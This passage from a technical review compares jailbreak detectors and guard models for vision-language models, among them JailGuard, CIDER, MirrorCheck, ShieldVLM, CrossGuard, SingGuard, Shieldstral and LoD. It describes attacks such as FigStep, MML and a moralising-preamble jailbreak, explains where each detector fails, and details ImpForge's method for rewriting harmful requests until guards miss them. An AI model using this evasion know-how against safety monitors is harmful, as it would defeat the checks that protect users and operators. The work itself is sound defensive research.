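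Qwen refused nearly every copy of many perturbation-based attacks. The answers were stable, so the divergence was low and the attacks counted as missed, although the user received nothing harmful. JailGuard's refusal rule should catch most such cases, but Hua and colleagues do not mention the rule when describing their method. They may have left it out, or applied it only to the final verdict and not to the scores behind the AUROC. The second possibility would explain how JailGuard could flag attacks more often than harmless inputs with Qwen and still have an AUROC below 0.5.

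The tests also differ in what counts as an attack. Zhang and colleagues kept only attacks that had succeeded against the model in their experiments, while Hua and colleagues also count attacks that the model refuses. An operator who only wants to prevent harmful answers can ignore refused attacks, but one who wants to identify and block attackers needs to detect them too.

Attacks that succeed on every altered copy of an input are more dangerous, and JailGuard is less likely to notice them. One text in Hua and colleagues' test asked how to predict someone's personality from their facial features. Qwen answered several reworded versions in the same helpful way, so the responses diverged little and JailGuard let the request through. FigStep, which writes the harmful request in an image, also often succeeded repeatedly against LLaVA. This is unsurprising, because large printed letters stay readable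 when the image is slightly blurred or has fewer colours.

Another attack told the model to begin with a moralising speech, then drop its objections and answer. One copy produced an ordinary refusal, and another produced the same kind of refusal followed by harmful advice. The shared opening dominated the averaged word vectors, so the two answers looked similar. The refusal rule might catch this attack by accident if every answer begins with an apology.

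Most of the false alarms that Hua and colleagues describe came from VizWiz, the collection of blind users' photographs and questions. Rotating a picture can change the model's answer, and sometimes it also changes the correct answer, as when a user asks which way an arrow points. Zhang and colleagues note that rotation can significantly affect what an image means, yet they use it for about a third of the altered images. Leaving out rotation would help with such questions, but not with images that are already hard to read. In one example, a user asked for the characters in a blurry CAPTCHA (the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs), and the model read them differently in each copy.

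### CIDER: compare the image with a cleaner version

Xu and colleagues developed CIDER only for perturbation-based attacks, in which an attacker adjusts an image's pixels until a model becomes more likely to give a particular harmful answer. They argue that this brings some of the request's content into the image, which moves the image's embedding closer to that of the harmful text.

They checked this with 40 harmful requests, five attack images and five ordinary photographs. The attack images were closer to the request in almost every comparison. But the similarities varied so much from one request to another that no single threshold separated attack images from ordinary ones. CIDER therefore compares each image with cleaner versions of itself. It runs a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, for up to 350 steps and takes a new embedding every 50. It flags the input if, for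 any of these versions,

cos(E_text, E_original) − cos(E_text, E_denoised) > τ.

To take invented numbers, denoising might lower an attack image's similarity to the request from 0.20 to 0.14 and an ordinary photograph's from 0.17 to 0.16. The drops are 0.06 and 0.01, so a threshold of 0.03 would separate them. Xu and colleagues set the threshold τ so that 95% of ordinary images passed when paired with harmful requests.

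CIDER gets its embeddings from LLaVA's encoders, whichever model it protects. It doesn't need answers from the protected model, so it can protect a proprietary one.

CIDER caught 79.7% of 800 perturbation-based attacks. With CIDER, the share of attacks that succeeded against LLaVA fell from 60% to zero, so LLaVA gave no harmful answers to the attacks CIDER missed. CIDER also caught 93.9% of attacks whose perturbations were computed by a different method. But the 800 attacks combined 160 requests with probably only five images, perhaps the same five as in the earlier check, so the main test is weak evidence of how well CIDER works on other images.

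Xu and colleagues also found that many attack images still worked after denoising, which is evidence against the fragility assumption even for perturbation-based attacks. CIDER can detect such an image even though the attack still works, because it needs only a measurable drop in similarity.

CIDER made the models much less useful to ordinary users. The models' scores on MM-Vet, the test of ordinary abilities, fell by about 30%. CIDER refuses the inputs it flags and passes the rest to the model unchanged, so it must have refused questions worth about 30% of the score, even though its threshold was meant to stop only 5% of ordinary images.

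CIDER's many false alarms may result from how Xu and colleagues set its threshold. They paired ordinary photographs with harmful requests that usually had nothing to do with the pictures, whereas a real user's question normally concerns the picture. If denoising removes details that the question mentions, the similarity between the question and the picture drops even though the input is harmless. Xu and colleagues instead blame CIDER's strict policy of refusing every flagged input, and suggest several thresholds for different types of content. That might soften the response to a false alarm, but it wouldn't explain why false alarms are so common.

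### MirrorCheck: describe the image and draw it again

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different kind of attack, in which altered pixels make a VLM misdescribe an image. For example, the model might describe an altered photograph of a cat as showing a bus. A text-to-image generator given that description will draw a bus, and the mismatch with the photograph reveals the attack.

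In symbols, the protected model F produces a text t from the image x and a prompt p, and the generator G produces a new image from t:

t = F(x, p), x′ = G(t).

MirrorCheck computes embeddings of x and x′ with an image encoder and flags the input if their cosine similarity is below a threshold. It can also average the similarity over several encoders. The method is black-box because it needs only the protected model's text output. A more elaborate version picks the generator and encoders at random and adds noise to the encoders, which is meant to make the detector harder to evade.

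With one randomly chosen encoder, the average similarity for descriptions by the captioning model BLIP was 0.71 for ordinary images and 0.48 for attacked ones. Using ten encoders detected the same attack on BLIP with 93.0% accuracy and an attack on LLaVA with 84.5%. Fares and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the largest difference between the true and false positive rates, so the operator needs labelled attacks to set it.

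These results don't carry over directly to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak doesn't have to make the model describe an image incorrectly. If an image contains written instructions for making a weapon and the model describes it accurately, a picture generated from that description may closely resemble the original. The comparison can also fail on harmless questions. A user who asks how many people are in a photograph may get the answer "three", and a picture generated from that word alone could look nothing like the photograph. The operator could ask the model for a full description as well as the answer, but an attack might affect only one of them.

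### The three methods on the same attacks

Liang and colleagues compared JailGuard, CIDER and MirrorCheck with LoD, their white-box detector, on six kinds of attack. Four manipulate the visible or written prompt, and two are perturbation-based. Another version of their work uses five of the six. The table gives the average AUROC for each protected model, first for six attacks and then for five.

| Protected model | JailGuard | CIDER | MirrorCheck |
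|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.48 / 0.73 | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.57 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.49 |
| CogVLM | 0.59 / 0.74 | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.58 |

Most of these averages are close to chance. The extra attack doesn't explain why JailGuard's results differ so much between the versions. In the six-attack version, its average with LLaVA is still 0.48 when only the five shared attacks are counted, so something else in the set-up must have changed. JailGuard also scored below chance in Nian and colleagues' test, so the lower figures are not unusual.

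Detection performance differed widely between attacks, which the averages do not show. On MML, a prompt-manipulation attack, JailGuard's AUROC in the six-attack version was between 0.23 and 0.40 for all three models. The answers to altered attacks therefore tended to vary less than the answers to altered harmless inputs, the opposite of the fragility assumption. MirrorCheck did well on VAJM, a perturbation-based attack, when it protected LLaVA (0.91), but poorly when it protected Qwen (0.35). These two results were almost the same in the five-attack version, so the difference between them is probably not due to chance in one test.

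CIDER's results on VAJM are the most surprising, because Xu and colleagues developed and tested CIDER with this attack. With LLaVA, its AUROC was 0.30 in one version and 0.35 in the other, so harmless inputs usually had larger drops in similarity than attacks. The problem with matching questions and pictures could explain both this and the losses on MM-Vet. Xu and colleagues' own detection test could not reveal the problem because it paired even the ordinary photographs with harmful requests.

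An operator could check this explanation by measuring the drop for ordinary questions paired with the pictures they are about. Setting the threshold on those pairs would bring the false positive rate back to the intended 5%. But if harmless inputs have larger drops than attacks, the new threshold would miss most of the attacks CIDER was built to catch.

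## How do separately trained guard models compare, and can they judge image and text together?

JailDAM is designed to detect harm without harmful training examples. Guard models, by contrast, learn from thousands or millions of labelled examples. They are still black-box detectors because they don't need access to the protected model's internals.

Two guards released in 2026 also accept a written policy with each input, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. Earlier guards missed most harm that arises only when a picture and a sentence are combined. ShieldVLM and CrossGuard, trained on data built for this problem, catch much more of this harm.

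### From policy, image and text to a verdict

Most recent image guards are VLMs fine-tuned for this task. ShieldVLM, for example, receives a list of risk categories with definitions, followed by an image and a text. It writes an analysis, then a label (safe or unsafe), then the category that the input violates. Cui and colleagues train it to examine the text and the image separately, then consider what they could lead to together before deciding.

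Shieldstral skips the analysis and returns a score. It reads a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?" together with the content, and computes

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

where z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the next word being "yes" or "no". If z_yes is 1.2 and z_no is 2.0, s is 0.31. This is below the standard threshold of 0.5, so the input passes. The operator can lower the threshold to catch more harm at the price of more false alarms.

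Developers usually report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, but its baseline depends on the share of test inputs that are harmful. If half are harmful, a guard that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

### Guards with fixed categories

Early image filters were small networks that recognised one kind of content, such as pornography. In 2024, LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3 Vision replaced them with fine-tuned VLMs, which encode far more knowledge about the world. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* reports that LlavaGuard's training varied the policy but always used the same nine categories. The Llama Guard family began with six categories and later adopted thirteen from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The paper argues that such guards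 cannot recognise a category outside their list. It isn't neutral, since it proposes a rival method, but the claim is plausible because training on only one list does little to teach a guard to follow another.

Both guards performed poorly in outside tests. Zhang, Li and Lu (2026) found in *CrossGuard* that Llama Guard 3 Vision missed 34.3% of the attacks from JailBreakV-28K and LlavaGuard missed 90.7%. LlavaGuard was built to rate images, and many JailBreakV-28K attacks put the harm in the text, which may explain much of the gap.

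### Learning to explain a verdict

Some newer guard models output an explanation with each label. People can't write explanations for hundreds of thousands of examples, so developers generate them with larger models. To build OmniGuard, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected over 210,000 labelled samples of text, images, video and audio. They gave a large model each sample with its correct label and asked it to explain the label. They then trained two smaller models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to produce the label, the violated categories and the explanation.

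*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) starts in the same way, training models of the same two sizes on 181,000 samples, again covering text, images, video and audio. It then adds a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several outputs for the same input and training makes the better ones more likely. This stage uses only inputs for which some outputs are right and others wrong, since the rest are either too easy or too hard for the model to learn much from them.

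The reward for an output in the required format is

R = R_acc − R_con.

R_acc gives half a point for correctly labelling the user's prompt and half a point for correctly labelling a model's answer to it. R_con penalises length only if both labels are correct. With a target length of 200 tokens and a maximum penalty of 0.2, a fully correct output of 400 tokens loses about 0.15 and scores 0.85. An output with one wrong label scores 0.5 at any length, so the guard model can still explore long explanations for cases it gets wrong.

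This set-up includes the protected model's answer. GuardReasoner-Omni may perform differently if it has to decide from the prompt alone, before the protected model answers.

Cui and colleagues tested whether explanations help by training ShieldVLM to give only a label. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 84.2% on harm that arises from combining image and text, but from 89.2% to 83.7% on openly harmful material from other datasets. They suggest that without the analysis, the model relies on superficial patterns that don't carry over to new data. However, the large model that wrote the training explanations already had the correct label. A guard trained this way can produce a convincing explanation for a wrong verdict, so an operator shouldn't treat the explanation as proof.

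### Supplying the policy at run time

SingGuard (June 2026) comes from the Chinese company Ant Group and has versions with 2 and 8 billion parameters. In *SingGuard* (2026), its team describes a guard that takes the content x and a policy P, a list of rules in ordinary language, and returns

f(x, P) → (y, z, c).

Here y is the label, z is an optional explanation and c is the rule that the content breaks. In the explanation, the guard marks each rule in turn as hit, not hit or not applicable.

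A guard model may not follow a new policy in its prompt. If it has always seen weapons labelled unsafe, it may keep flagging them even when the prompt allows them. The SingGuard team therefore gave the same content different labels under different policies. They narrowed a rule or added an exemption to make an unsafe example safe, or widened a rule to make a safe one unsafe. They also reworded the rules and changed their order and titles so the model couldn't rely on familiar wording.

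The full training set has about 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 multimodal ones, and more than a million of the combined samples include explanations. Agreement among several large models determined the labels. This method was over 90% accurate on an internal human-labelled set, so some errors probably remain in the training data.

SingGuard can answer quickly, reason at length, or choose between the two. In the last mode, it first answers only "safe" or "unsafe" and computes its confidence by dividing the probability of that word by the sum of both words' probabilities. If the confidence is below the operator's threshold, it goes on to a full analysis. For example, if "safe" has a probability of 0.55 and "unsafe" has 0.15, the confidence is 0.55/0.70, or 0.79, so a threshold of 0.9 would lead to a full analysis.

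The first word can also bias the analysis that follows, because the model may just justify it. During reinforcement learning, the team excluded the first word from the update and rewarded the final answer, so that the model could learn to correct a wrong first word in its analysis. This doesn't help if the model stops after the first word. When a new rule reverses the usual verdict, the quick answer could be confident and wrong, so an operator with unusual rules may need the slow mode throughout.

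Shieldstral (August 2026), from the French company Mistral, handles policies more simply. Each request contains an instruction about context and strictness, one yes/no question and the content. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the instruction can also define what counts as unsafe. Mistral calls it a 3-billion-parameter model, but its specification page, *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), lists 3.8 billion. The weights are openly available.

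Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained Shieldstral on about 54.1 million samples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million texts that a language model wrote for the purpose, and 4.5 million samples with images. The public datasets use incompatible categories, so the developers combined them by turning each label into the answer to a yes/no question.

The method depends on asking different questions about the same content. For the written texts, a language model rewrote a harmless text so that it violates one category but not a closely related category. One such text, which proposes setting a house on fire while the people in it sleep, is labelled "yes" for a question about encouraging physical violence and "no" for one about the related category. A model that only detects harm in general would get one of the two questions wrong.

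On a validation set with new categories, training on public data alone gave a precision of 90.8%, a recall of 46.0% and an F1 of 61.1%. About 62% of that set violates the rule in question, so a guard that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 77%. Adding these written texts to the training data raised F1 to 84.4%, and averaging the weights of three versions of the model then raised it to 88.7%.

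### A written rule or a bank of phrases?

Both a concept bank and a run-time policy let an operator cover a new subject without collecting new harmful examples. For example, a ticket exchange that wanted to stop people from making counterfeit tickets would have to add phrases to JailDAM's concept bank and retrain its autoencoder, whereas with SingGuard or Shieldstral it would only have to write a sentence in the policy.

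A sentence can also contain an exception, such as allowing questions about how to tell whether a ticket is genuine. The bank can't store this distinction, because the allowed and forbidden questions are both about counterfeit tickets. Exceptions matter even more for images. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* includes a test policy that forbids hate symbols but allows a Nazi flag in a museum exhibit and a swastika in a Hindu, Buddhist or Jain context. JailDAM's phrase "neo-Nazi symbols" would probably be close to all of these pictures.

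However, the guard may not follow the sentence correctly. On the SingGuard team's own test of changing rules, SingGuard's slow mode was 74.2% accurate, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general VLM.

Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3% on its developers' test of new categories, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a much larger OpenAI guard that reasons before answering, reached 94.1%. Shieldstral's score can't be compared with SingGuard's because their tests differ too much. SingGuard's test is probably harder because its rules can reverse an example's usual label, while Shieldstral's covers ordinary kinds of harm under new names and groupings. Shieldstral's test also contains only text, and its image training covered 14 categories in about 2,000 wordings, so its score doesn't show how well it would apply a new rule to an image.

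Replacing a policy can also remove protection by accident. According to the documentation for the smaller version, inclusionAI's *SingGuard-2b*, a supplied policy replaces the default one, and the guard applies only the new rules. An operator who supplied a single rule about ticket fraud would lose the default rule about violent crime. Keeping the default policy can also be a problem, because it covers "political advocacy" and "attacks on political figures", which many services would want to allow.

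A concept bank doesn't require collecting harmful examples, but this matters little to an operator who uses SingGuard or Shieldstral, because those models' developers have already collected them. With either approach, the operator would need some labelled examples to test whether a new rule works.

### How far can the scores be compared?

The table summarises the three guards from 2026. All the scores come from the guards' own developers.

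| | GuardReasoner-Omni | SingGuard | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 or 7 billion | 2 or 8 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Training samples | 181,000 | About 3.1 million | About 54.1 million |
| Inputs | Text, image, video, audio | Text, image | Text, image |
| Output | Explanation and labels | Label and rule, with optional explanation | Score |
| Policy at run time | Not part of its described input | Yes | Yes |
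| Average F1 on tests with images | 92.4% on five (larger model) | Claimed best in its comparison | 83.8% on three |

GuardReasoner-Omni's 92.4% and Shieldstral's 83.8% can't be compared directly because they are averages over different tests. GuardReasoner-Omni also had an advantage on four of its five image benchmarks (VLGuard, LlavaGuard's test, UnsafeBench and SPA-VL) because it trained on data from the same datasets. Only the fifth, HoliSafe, was not in its training mix. The developers presumably kept the test examples separate, but examples from one dataset share sources and labelling habits. The same group's previous guard, GuardReasoner-VL, averaged 76.1% on these five benchmarks, and it's unclear how much of the improvement would remain on unfamiliar data.

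Model size made little difference. The smaller GuardReasoner-Omni scored half a point lower than the larger one on images and nearly two points higher on text.

The SingGuard team tested its guard on 35 datasets in six groups and reports that it had the highest average F1 in every group. The team also built a benchmark of 56,340 examples. About 68% of the image and image-text examples are harmless but touch on sensitive subjects, such as medical or artistic material, so the benchmark tests for false alarms better than one with only attacks. But the same team chose the categories for both the guard and the benchmark, so other guards may score lower because their policies differ from SingGuard's.

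Some guards have been tested by teams other than their developers. Calvi and colleagues measured an average F1 of 77.6% for OmniGuard on the three image benchmarks where Shieldstral scored 83.8%. OmniGuard came second, so it also performed well in a competitor's test. LlavaGuard scored highest on its own benchmark, at 81.4%. Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, a newer model from Meta with 12 billion parameters, and found an average F1 of 38.8% on images. These testers were all promoting a competing guard, so an evaluation by a group without one would be more convincing.

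### Harm that exists only in the combination

Most of these benchmarks contain an image or a text that is harmful on its own. Combined harm requires a different ability. Take the earlier example of chrysanthemums at a wedding, and compare it with a funeral in the same culture:

| | Picture of a wedding | Picture of a funeral |
|---|---|---|
| "I've brought white chrysanthemums" | Insulting | Fitting |
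| "I've brought confetti to throw" | Fitting | Insulting |

Both sentences and both pictures are harmless on their own. Each appears in one insulting pair and one fitting pair, so neither the sentence nor the picture alone indicates the right label.

Suppose a detector scores the text and the image separately and adds the two scores. It might give 0.2 to the chrysanthemums, 0.3 to the confetti, 0.1 to the wedding and 0.4 to the funeral. The insulting pairs, chrysanthemums with the wedding and confetti with the funeral, then score 0.3 and 0.7, and the fitting pairs score 0.6 and 0.4. A threshold low enough to catch both insults would also flag both fitting pairs.

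Different numbers wouldn't help. The two insulting pairs together contain each sentence and each picture exactly once, and so do the two fitting pairs. If a(t) is the score for a text and b(v) the score for an image, then

[a(flowers) + b(wedding)] + [a(confetti) + b(funeral)] = [a(flowers) + b(funeral)] + [a(confetti) + b(wedding)].

The insulting pairs always have the same total as the fitting ones, so they can't both score higher than both fitting pairs.

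JailDAM also measures text and image separately. If its autoencoder returns nearly the same numbers for every input, as it might with normalised embeddings, the error is just a text term plus an image term, and JailDAM can't judge the two together. If the autoencoder has learned more than this, it can use the image similarities when it reconstructs the text similarities, so an unusual combination could raise the error. But its only inputs are similarities to harmful phrases, which may contain too little information about flowers or weddings for it to detect an unusual combination.

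Zhang, Li and Lu tested JailDAM on SIUO, a benchmark of 167 hand-made image-text pairs that are harmful only in combination. JailDAM missed 136 (81.4%). It also blocked most of the harmless questions from MMBench, a general test of VLMs. If both tests used the same threshold, JailDAM scored these harmful pairs as less suspicious than ordinary questions, so changing the threshold would not solve the problem.

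A VLM guard processes words and image together, so it can connect the flowers with the wedding, but it doesn't necessarily learn to. Cui and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 Vision 210 prompts that were harmful only in combination and 210 harmless ones. Its accuracy was 52.1% and its F1 on the harmful prompts was 8.2%, so it must have caught 9 of the 210 harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. On openly harmful prompts and harmless ones from other datasets, its accuracy was 73.2%.

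### Building the missing examples

Openly harmful text and images are easy to find online, but text-image pairs that are harmful only in combination are rare. For ShieldVLM, Cui and colleagues assembled 2,100 such pairs, taking 626 from existing benchmarks and creating the other 1,474.

GPT-4o first listed harmful situations, then split each into a sentence and an image description, each harmless on its own. An image generator produced the image from the description. GPT-4o checked that each part was safe and that the combination still conveyed the harm, and revised the pair if either check failed. Human annotators then corrected or removed unsuitable pairs.

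Half of the pairs are statements, such as social media posts, and half are prompts for a VLM. Cui and colleagues also generated answers to the prompts so ShieldVLM could learn to judge conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 4,238 examples, half of them safe, which took about 1.5 hours on four GPUs.

Zhang, Li and Lu automated the process further for CrossGuard. Their system, ImpForge, starts with an openly harmful request and finds a harmless photograph of something it mentions. A language model then rewrites the request, and reinforcement learning rewards it for meeting three conditions:

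- An existing text guard should consider the new sentence safe.
- The sentence and picture together should still mean roughly the same as the original request.
- The words of the sentence should have little in common with the picture.

For the third condition, the reward is

R_overlap = 1 − average over words w of max(0, cos(w, image) − 0.2).

A word lowers the reward only if its similarity to the picture exceeds 0.2. Naming the object in the photograph therefore lowers the reward, so the rewriter learns to use words like "this" instead. In one example, a question about stealing a tyre from a car became "How do I remove this without disturbing the neighbors?", with a picture that shows the missing object.

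The rewriting made requests much harder to detect. Llama Guard 3 Vision missed 47.6% of the original requests when they were paired with the same kind of pictures, and 97.2% of the rewritten ones. HiddenDetect, a white-box detector, missed 4.0% before rewriting and 71.4% after.

CrossGuard is LLaVA-1.5-7B fine-tuned on 1,616 examples. Half are ordinary questions about images, and the other half is split about equally among four kinds of attack. Only one of these kinds, about 200 examples, comes from ImpForge.

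### How much did this training help?

ShieldVLM reached 91.2% accuracy on the prompts where Llama Guard 3 Vision reached 52.1%. The published figures imply that it caught 176 of the 210 harmful prompts and flagged 3 of the 210 harmless ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, caught 68 and flagged 2. The gain over larger general models was much smaller. With the same instructions and no special training, two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 87.5% and 89.0%. ShieldVLM's accuracy was lower on whole conversations, at 74.8%.

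CrossGuard missed 9 of SIUO's 167 pairs (5.4%), HiddenDetect missed 44.9%, and Llama Guard 3 Vision missed 89.8%. LlavaGuard appears to have missed 90.4%. The paper's main table seems to list the results for Llama Guard 3 Vision and LlavaGuard in a different column order from the rest, but 90.4% is the only one of LlavaGuard's five figures that corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 167.

Most of CrossGuard's gain came from the new examples. A version trained without ImpForge's data still missed 60.3% of the pairs, although it did about as well as the full version on JailBreakV-28K and FigStep. Training a guard on openly harmful inputs therefore doesn't enable it to catch combined harm reliably, but adding a couple of hundred suitable examples can make a large difference.

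The two papers don't establish whether the guards combine image and text, because their harmful and harmless examples come from different sources. Many of ShieldVLM's harmful pictures came from an image generator, while its harmless statements were paired with photographs from MS-COCO, so a guard could learn to recognise generated images instead. In CrossGuard's training data, ImpForge's rewriter tends to produce vague sentences that refer to the picture, while the harmless questions come from an ordinary collection, so a guard could learn to flag vague wording. Such shortcuts are a real risk, since one model could separate harmful from harmless pairs in HoliSafe quite well from the text alone, as the first section described.

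CrossGuard's result on SIUO is some evidence that it doesn't rely on such a shortcut, because people wrote SIUO's pairs by hand and none were in the training data. But all 167 pairs are harmful, so the result doesn't show how often CrossGuard would flag similar harmless pairs. Zhang, Li and Lu measured false alarms on MMBench, where CrossGuard let through most of the questions, but those questions don't resemble SIUO's pairs.

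A better test would give each harmful pair a harmless counterpart that differs only in the image or only in the text, as in the table of weddings and funerals. For the picture of the tyre, the counterpart could be "How do I remove this without scratching the rim?" A guard that flagged both questions would be reacting to the picture or the wording, while one that flagged only the harmful question would be closer to judging the request as a whole.

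The guards from 2026 differ in how they treat combined harm. SingGuard's training data includes requests that its developers split between image and text, and its benchmark includes such cases too. Shieldstral is also trained to judge image and text together, but its rule for image datasets labels a pair unsafe only if at least one part is unsafe on its own. Under that rule, the chrysanthemums at the wedding would count as safe. Shieldstral's 83.8% score comes from three benchmarks that mostly test whether an image or a request is harmful in itself, so an operator worried about combined harm would have to test for it separately.

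## How much accuracy does access to the model's internals add?

Hua and colleagues built two detectors that read a VLM's hidden states. On their mixed benchmark, these detectors have an AUROC 0.01 to 0.07 higher than JailDAM-RCS, the best black-box detector in the test. Their AUROC is up to 0.20 higher than the original JailDAM's, but most of that difference comes from training on harmful examples, which JailDAM-RCS also does.

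### What hidden states and gradients reveal

CLIP's embedding reflects only how CLIP represents an input. The protected model may represent the same input differently, especially if an attacker has computed pixel changes to mislead that particular model. The protected model's hidden states directly reflect how it processed the image and text.

LoD and RCS both read the hidden state at the last position of the input. Each position in these models can draw on everything before it, so the last one can combine the image, the request and the operator's instructions. The model also uses it to choose the first word of its answer. Hua and colleagues found that one of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.977 when it used the last position, 0.908 when it used the average of the last five and 0.727 when it used the average of all positions.

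Gradients provide different information, because they show how the model's weights would need to change for it to agree to a request. If the model has learned to refuse harmful requests, those changes should follow a characteristic pattern when the request is harmful.

### GradSafe, HiddenDetect and NEARSIDE

GradSafe looks for this pattern by pairing each input with the answer "Sure" and computing the gradients for that word. It first does this for two harmful and two harmless reference requests and averages the gradients of the harmful ones. It then keeps only the rows and columns of the weight matrices where cosine similarity to this average is, on average, more than 1 higher for the harmful references than for the harmless ones. This requires the harmless references to point away from the harmful pattern on average. A new input's score is its mean similarity to the stored pattern, and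 GradSafe flags scores above 0.25.

HiddenDetect measures how close the model's hidden states are to refusal, using their cosine similarity to a pattern built from words that people chose as typical of refusals. NEARSIDE scores an input by how far it lies along a single direction in embedding space.

Fixed rules like these can work very well on one attack and fail on another. In Liang and colleagues' test with LLaVA, GradSafe had an AUROC of 0.990 on MML, a prompt-manipulation attack, and 0.035 on UMK, which optimises both an image and a text prefix. The second result is far below chance, although Liang and colleagues call it near-random, so GradSafe scored almost every UMK attack as safer than the harmless inputs. Reversing the score would catch UMK and miss MML. HiddenDetect had the opposite problem, with an AUROC of 0.837 on UMK and 0.327 on MML.

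### LoD: a safety estimate from every layer

LoD trains one small classifier for each layer of the protected model. For a hidden state eˡ at layer l, the classifier computes

Cₗ(eˡ) = sigmoid(w · eˡ + b),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights w and the constant b differ from layer to layer. The result estimates how likely it is that the model represents the input as unsafe at that layer.

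The training data for these classifiers are 100 pairs of inputs. Each pair has a harmful request from AdvBench and a harmless question from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, and an image generator made a matching picture for each text. LoD keeps only the layers whose classifiers are at least 90% accurate on separate pairs. The probabilities from those layers form a list S, and an autoencoder trained on 320 harmless inputs tries to rebuild it. The final score is the squared error

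δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖²,

where Ŝ is the rebuilt list.

As an invented example, suppose LoD keeps three layers and the autoencoder always returns the typical harmless values (0.05, 0.04, 0.03). A new harmless input with (0.10, 0.08, 0.04) gets an error of about 0.004. A jailbreak with (0.60, 0.55, 0.20) gets 0.59, well above the threshold of 0.253 that Liang and colleagues chose for LLaVA. The jailbreak looks safest at the last layer, since attackers mainly need to change the model's output. Liang and colleagues found that in the middle layers, attacks have higher average probabilities than harmless inputs but lower ones than plainly harmful requests.

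The classifiers and the autoencoder are both necessary. When Liang and colleagues replaced the classifiers' outputs with features from HiddenDetect, the average AUROC fell, in one case from 0.982 to 0.811. When they replaced the autoencoder with a separate threshold for each layer, the average was 0.857 to 0.875, because the ranges for harmless and attacked inputs overlap by more than 40% in a typical layer.

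### LoD's results

The table gives the average AUROC over six attacks, followed by the lowest AUROC on any one attack. It includes MirrorCheck because that method's lowest AUROC was the highest among the three black-box methods.

| Detector | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck (black-box) | 0.56 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.26 | 0.60 / 0.43 |
| GradSafe | 0.63 / 0.03 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.64 / 0.36 |
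| HiddenDetect | 0.82 / 0.33 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.83 / 0.70 |
| LoD | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.88 |

All the white-box detectors have higher averages than MirrorCheck. But with LLaVA, the worst results of GradSafe and HiddenDetect are lower than MirrorCheck's worst result, so access to internals doesn't by itself prevent very poor results.

LoD's worst results are all on MML, and they are more serious than the AUROC suggests. With a threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs, LoD caught on average 49% of attacks on LLaVA, 76% on Qwen and 72% on CogVLM, but no MML attacks on any of the three models. The black-box methods caught at most 8% of attacks on average.

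A detector with an AUROC of 0.96 can still miss every attack if its threshold is strict. This would happen if every MML attack scored higher than 96% of harmless inputs but lower than the remaining 4%, and the threshold flagged only 1% of harmless inputs. With a looser threshold, meant to flag 10% of harmless inputs, LoD's F1 on MML with LLaVA was 0.955, which is consistent with catching every attack. Whether LoD can stop MML therefore depends almost entirely on how many false alarms the operator accepts.

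MML mirrors the harmful text in an image and gives the model a scrambled list of its words. The model has to reconstruct the request and then write about it. It may do some of the reconstruction while answering, so the hidden state before the answer may not yet contain the full request. GradSafe also works before the model answers and ranks MML attacks almost perfectly, so the attacks are already detectable by then, though possibly only because MML's prompts use fixed wording.

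LoD seems to handle unfamiliar harmless inputs better than JailDAM does. Liang and colleagues trained it on GQA and tested it on the newer version of MM-Vet, where the average score with LLaVA was 0.104. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, the average was 0.029 for art, 0.102 for computer science and 0.113 for mathematics. The averages for the six attacks were between 0.48 and 0.90. LoD probably does better because its classifiers discard most of the visible differences between harmless subjects before the autoencoder measures anything. However, Liang and colleagues did not test the medical images that caused JailDAM's worst errors.

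The five-attack version of the work reports higher scores for Liang and colleagues' detector, with an average AUROC of 0.9999 on each of the three models and 1.0000 on MML. The six-attack figures are more credible because a larger test, with over 2,300 MML attacks, gave nearly the same averages.

### RCS: choosing a layer

RCS uses a single layer and compares each input with both harmless and harmful examples. To choose the layer, Hua and colleagues use 100 pairs of nearly identical requests, one harmless and one harmful. They measure how well each layer separates the two groups in three ways:

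- The margin is the width of the widest gap that a flat boundary can leave between the groups, with some allowance for inputs on the wrong side.
- The silhouette score of an input is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the other. For a = 2 and b = 5, it is 0.6.
- The third measure divides the distance between the groups' averages by the typical distance within a group.

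Rescaling the three measures and averaging them gives each layer a combined score. In LLaVA, which has 32 layers, layers 16, 15 and 14 scored highest. The combined score correlated above 0.8 with the detectors' actual performance at each layer. An operator doesn't need matched pairs to choose layers, since the ordinary training data pointed to nearby ones (17, 18 and 16).

### RCS: the projection and the score

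LLaVA's hidden state has 4,096 entries, which is a lot for detectors that learn from only 2,000 examples. RCS therefore trains a small network g to reduce it to 256. The network minimises L_dataset + 5 × L_sep, where

L_dataset = Σ_same ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖ + Σ_different max(0, m_d − ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖),

L_sep = max(0, m_s − ‖μ_harmless − μ_harmful‖).

Here gᵢ is the shortened version of input i, and the two μ are the averages of the harmless and harmful inputs. The first sum pulls inputs from the same dataset together, and the second pushes inputs from different datasets apart until they are at least m_d apart. L_sep pushes the two averages away from each other until they are at least m_s apart.

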